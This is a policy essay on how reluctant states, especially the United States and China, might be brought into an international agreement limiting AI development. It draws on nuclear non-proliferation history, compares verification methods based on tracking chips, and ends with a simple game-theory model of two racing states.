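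Rivals have sometimes agreed on limits while remaining rivals. Il Giornale's *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia*, an Italian opinion piece, notes that Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis. According to one work in Hatz's review, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. These examples explain why the treaty's sponsors wanted limits, but not why holdouts joined. None of the five late joiners joined because it feared its own weapons. But an AI agreement would need the United States as a sponsor, and the United States is also the most likely holdout, so the sponsors' history may be more relevant.

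### A change of government, or fear of the next one

President Menem brought Argentina into a treaty that his predecessors had refused, and some South African officials wanted the country's nuclear bombs gone before the ANC took power. A change of government could similarly bring a holdout into an AI agreement if the ruling coalition, rather than the whole country, opposes joining. A successor may join after that coalition loses power, or a coalition that expects to lose power may join first to limit what its successor can do.

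The United States offers some evidence for this. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. The blog post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slow. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

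However, Trump remains president until January 2029, and Congress cannot negotiate a treaty in his place. The new Congress may also make a deal with China harder. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects a more "tit-for-tat" relationship once the new Congress convenes. Americans who think AI is moving too fast may still not want Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

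Congress could indirectly help bring the United States into an AI agreement by restricting American AI companies first, because the country would then give up less by joining. France found it easy to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it already controlled its nuclear exports.

A government's fear of its successor seems a weaker motive for joining an AI agreement than it was for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke recommends letting members withdraw from an AI agreement on four months' notice, and under that rule a new government could quickly undo its predecessor's commitment. A government that deletes an AI model also cannot be sure that no copy survives, whereas de Klerk could melt down South Africa's bomb cores.

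### A cost to standing outside

France, China and Brazil joined partly because staying out had become awkward. The argument carries over as follows:

1. A government wants something that other governments can give or withhold, such as influence or respect.
2. They withhold it while that government refuses to limit AI.
3. So joining becomes worthwhile even if nobody has answered its objections.

In September 2026 several world leaders called for restraint in their speeches at the United Nations. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre 2026), a statement by a campaign group, welcomed the calls but wanted practical measures. Two months later Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "globalist" regulation, and Xi still gave him a lavish welcome. On this evidence, the United States has lost very little by refusing.

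An AI agreement would also begin with far fewer members than the NPT had when France and China joined. Prestige may even discourage states from accepting a limit. Hatz also reviews a study of the Space Race, which finds that the desire for prestige can drive technological competition. Perrin thought France's bomb had brought it prestige, and a government may feel the same about having the best AI.

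A holdout may still care more about one peer than about how many states have joined. For the United States, that peer is China. If China offered to accept a specific, checkable limit, the United States would be the only one of the two leading AI powers refusing it. China has supported international governance only in general terms, which puts much less pressure on the United States.

### Membership that lets a state keep what it has

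The NPT let France and China keep their arsenals. If an AI agreement can likewise leave existing models in use, and if a state will give up what it might build more readily than what it already uses, the leading states could have less to lose by joining.

Several proposals follow this reasoning, including the draft by Scher and colleagues. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers suggested producing "inference-only" chips instead of today's AI chips for perhaps ten years. These could run existing models efficiently but would be of little practical use for training new ones. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, wrote in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the chips could also be designed to accept only approved models.

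A freeze suits the leading country better than those behind it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one author in Hatz's review, it did so because it believed the plan would cement American dominance. China might reject an AI freeze for the same reason.

An agreement could let every member use the same approved models, so that a state would lose less by being behind when the freeze began. The leader would then have to share its best models or their benefits, which would make the freeze less attractive to it.

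### Why a capability cut-off rewards racing

If an AI agreement gave special rights to states above some level of AI ability, negotiators would struggle to find a cut-off date as good as the NPT's, which had passed before any state could rush to meet it.

Suppose negotiators announce that only states whose models match today's best within 12 months may keep them. A state seven months behind would qualify with five months to spare at its present pace. A state 14 months behind could qualify by progressing about 17 per cent faster, so it would have a strong reason to skimp on safety.

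Suppose instead that only states that have reached that level by the day the talks begin may keep such models. States would then gain nothing by racing during the talks. But if the talks last a year, the state seven months behind will probably reach that level before the talks end. To join, it would have to give up models its companies and ministries already use, much as India would have to give up its bombs to join the NPT. Because the gaps between states are so short, negotiators would have to choose between a later cutoff that encourages a race and an earlier one that creates new holdouts.

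Ability is also hard to measure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) called *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A government could exaggerate its results to qualify for special rights, or understate them to escape a limit.

For such reasons Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer a limit on the computing used in training. They point out that capability tests miss dangers nobody has thought of. But better algorithms let developers get more from the same computing, so a fixed limit soon goes out of date. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want experts to revise it regularly. If members may keep the models they already have, a computing limit also leaves them some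 reason to rush large training runs to completion before the agreement takes effect.

A temporary freeze on large training runs during the talks would reduce that incentive, if the negotiating states could check it. OpenAI's November proposal suggests another approach, letting developers go further once they show they can reliably monitor what their models do. States would then compete to improve their safeguards, which would be a much better race, but each state would still need a way to check its rivals' claims.

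### A rival willing to be inspected

The case for mutual inspection is simple:

1. A government would accept a limit if it could be confident that its rival was keeping to it.
2. The rival opens its chips and data centres to inspection on equal terms.
3. So the government can accept the limit without having to trust its rival.

The United States and China have not come close to meeting the second premise. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes their dialogue as covering testing methods and an incident channel, neither of which involves inspectors.

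Argentina and Brazil also began modestly, with presidential visits. ABACC's directors told Dunlap that the agency had depended on compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and a willingness to accept strict inspection. One of them said that trust had begun among engineers and then spread to political leaders. The US–China talks began with a treasury secretary and a vice premier, who may find it harder than engineers would to settle technical details.

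Dunlap doubts that the ABACC approach would work where only one rival has nuclear weapons, but finds it conceivable between two nuclear-armed rivals such as India and Pakistan. By that reasoning, the United States and China are reasonably well placed to use it, since both have AI models near the frontier.

Inspection could expose the secrets that keep the leader in AI ahead. According to Hatz, a history of American nuclear safety cooperation found that sharing complex technology required a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing sensitive information. Some AI checks need less access than others, so answering this worry depends on what each check can prove.

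### What inspectors could and could not prove

AI rollback would mean deleting a dangerous model or ending the work that could produce one. Inspectors in South Africa could compare the uranium that went into a plant with what came out, because the same uranium can't be in two places at once. But a model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training produces, and these can be copied without changing the original. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

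A 1987 treaty banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) cite this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and find no comparable way to detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. But the chips that train and run models are physical, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) build most of their proposals around them in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

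| Check | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and filming them | The declared chips are still in place | Whether undeclared chips exist, or what any chip is computing |
| Inspecting data centres and limiting the links between chips | Those chips could not efficiently join a large training run | Whether anyone has copied the models inside |
| Checking training records | Too little unexplained chip time remains for a banned run | Whether copies of earlier models survive elsewhere |

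Counting chips could start at once, because it needs only inspectors and cameras. Later, servers around the world might locate chips by timing their responses, since the delay shows roughly how far away each chip is. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Scher and Thiergart expect secret data centres to be hard to find, so they would track chips from the few factories that make them.

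Inspectors in a data centre could also restrict the connections between chips. For example, the chips might be split into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the links without seeing any code.

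Training records would list what each chip did and when. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the listed work in a data centre that both sides trust, and see whether the results match. They would then add up the chip time that nobody had explained. Suppose a state declares 1,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. In a year they could perform

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

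The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so a banned run would need only about 3 per cent of the year's chip time. To rule one out, inspectors would have to account for the other 97 per cent. With 100,000 chips, a banned run would need only about 0.03 per cent. As with the waste from South Africa's enrichment plant, a small error in a large total could hide what inspectors are looking for. These percentages are somewhat too pessimistic, because scattered bits of chip time would be awkward to train with.

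None of these checks can show that a state has declared every copy of a model. But running a hidden copy widely or training a successor still takes many chips, so controlling chips would limit what the copy could do. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblowers to help, and South Africa's case shows how much inspectors gain from a cooperative government. An agreement that stops new training is therefore easier to verify than one that requires states to destroy existing models.

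Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of their verification methods needed years of research. One kind of secure processor, which would attach to existing chips and check their work, might be ready to install after less than two years of design and testing. If governments don't fund this research until they want an agreement, they may have to rely on inspectors with much greater access, the kind of inspection states are least likely to accept.

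### Supplies tied to membership

Nuclear suppliers helped to bring Italy, Japan and South Korea into the NPT, and chip suppliers could play a similar role in an AI agreement. If a state needs advanced chips to develop frontier AI, and the states that control those chips sell them only to members, a holdout must join or fall behind. Hatz describes one such proposal, "Chips for Peace", in which members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and restrict supplies to non-members.

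The United States already uses access to chips as leverage, but not to get other countries to limit AI. Under its November rules on data centres abroad, companies based outside the United States need a licence to ship advanced American chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. None of the five countries can escape the rule by accepting limits on its own AI. South Africa's leaders resisted pressure for years because they did not expect concessions to bring relief, and the present chip controls offer none to countries that join an agreement.

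This approach has limits with China. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy while they try to develop their own. Argentina and Brazil responded to nuclear restrictions in much the same way. China can also retaliate. After Washington extended its export restrictions in September 2025, Beijing imposed sweeping controls on rare earths, and both governments later suspended their measures.

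Making access to chips depend on membership would probably work better on states that cannot make their own, such as the Gulf states. It would not bring in the United States, the main supplier. It might still help with China if the two countries negotiated together, because Washington would have less reason to withhold chips from a rival that had accepted inspection. Inference-only chips would be an obvious offer, since China could run existing models on them but not easily train better ones.

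### What a year's delay costs

The five nuclear holdouts took 23 to 30 years to join the treaty, and AI could change a great deal in a small fraction of that time. METR measures AI progress by the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original chart. At that rate, models could complete tasks eight times as long after a year.

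METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* of January 2026 estimated the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024, but about 196 days for the whole period since 2019. The table shows how many times longer the tasks would become during delays of different lengths.

| Delay | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 17 | 8 | 3.6 |
| 14 months, the time from France's announcement to its accession | 28 | 11 | 4.5 |
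| 25 months, from December 2026 to the end of Trump's term | About 375 | 76 | 15 |

These figures assume that the trend continues, which becomes less plausible the longer the delay. A four-month doubling time would mean 69 doublings over 23 years, which is too many to have any practical meaning. A model that can complete tasks eight times as long is also not eight times as dangerous or useful.

The measure works best for tasks that a computer can mark, such as coding. METR's November update included tasks that need more judgement, such as designing new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the models' tests useful. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI does much worse on real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than it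 would have on METR's trend.

Other evidence suggests that progress may be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, largely because of AI's help with research (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the report). METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot easily check the conclusion.

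Even at the slowest rate in the table, an agreement could be badly out of date by the time states ratified it. Delay also makes verification harder, because chips spread to more places and developers learn to train models across scattered data centres.

States could slow AI development while they negotiate. Amodei has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and has also suggested an agreement with China to set a "speed limit" on AI improving itself. A 90-day wait is about three-quarters of a four-month doubling period. It might give diplomats and inspectors time to catch up, though it would not replace a treaty.

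### Two rivals, one of them seven months behind

Suppose that two states, Leader and Follower, are racing to develop AI, and Follower is seven months behind. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, Leader's models can complete tasks about 3.4 times as long as Follower's. Each state can accept or refuse a limit with mutual inspection. The limit takes effect only if both accept.

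Let winning the race be worth 100, losing it 0, and a disaster that ruins both states −100. Racing brings a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If there is no disaster, Leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Refusing the limit is therefore worth

0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 100 = 62

to Leader. Under the limit there is no disaster and nobody wins outright. Leader's better models give it 60 and Follower gets 40, but inspection costs each of them 5 in exposed secrets. Accepting is worth 55 to Leader, so it refuses. Follower would accept, because the limit gives it 35 and racing only 8.

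Leader would do even worse by pausing alone. If the pause let Follower catch up and made the race even, Leader's value would fall to 0.9 × 50 − 10 = 35. OpenAI made a similar complaint about the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September 2026, and argued that common standards would let companies be cautious without falling behind.

The next table changes the numbers to see when Leader would accept.

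| Change | Value of refusing | Value of accepting | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 55 | Refuse |
| Inspection exposes no secrets | 62 | 60 | Refuse |
| Leader's chance of winning falls to 70 per cent | 53 | 55 | Accept |
| Other states impose a cost of 10 for refusing | 52 | 55 | Accept |
| The chance of disaster rises to 20 per cent | 44 | 55 | Accept |
| The same, but Follower has a 25 per cent chance of cheating undetected and winning | 44 | 40 | Refuse |

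In this example, better inspection does not persuade Leader to join while it thinks racing is fairly safe. Once it sees racing as more dangerous, its choice depends on whether inspectors can detect cheating. Verification research that had seemed to make no difference would then be decisive.

Leader switches from refusing an agreement to accepting one when the chance of disaster passes about 14 per cent. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, while Christiano puts the chance of a takeover in an unrestrained race at about 50 per cent. These are estimates of different events, but they fall on either side of 14 per cent. A government in Leader's position could therefore accept or refuse depending on which experts it believed.

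Follower may also refuse if it thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, because racing is then worth 44 to it and the limit only 35. Leader's estimate of 80 per cent and Follower's of 60 per cent cannot both be right, and exchanging test results might show which of them is mistaken. Results that convinced Follower it was unlikely to catch up would make it more willing to accept. But they would also confirm that Leader was well ahead, which is Leader's main reason to refuse.
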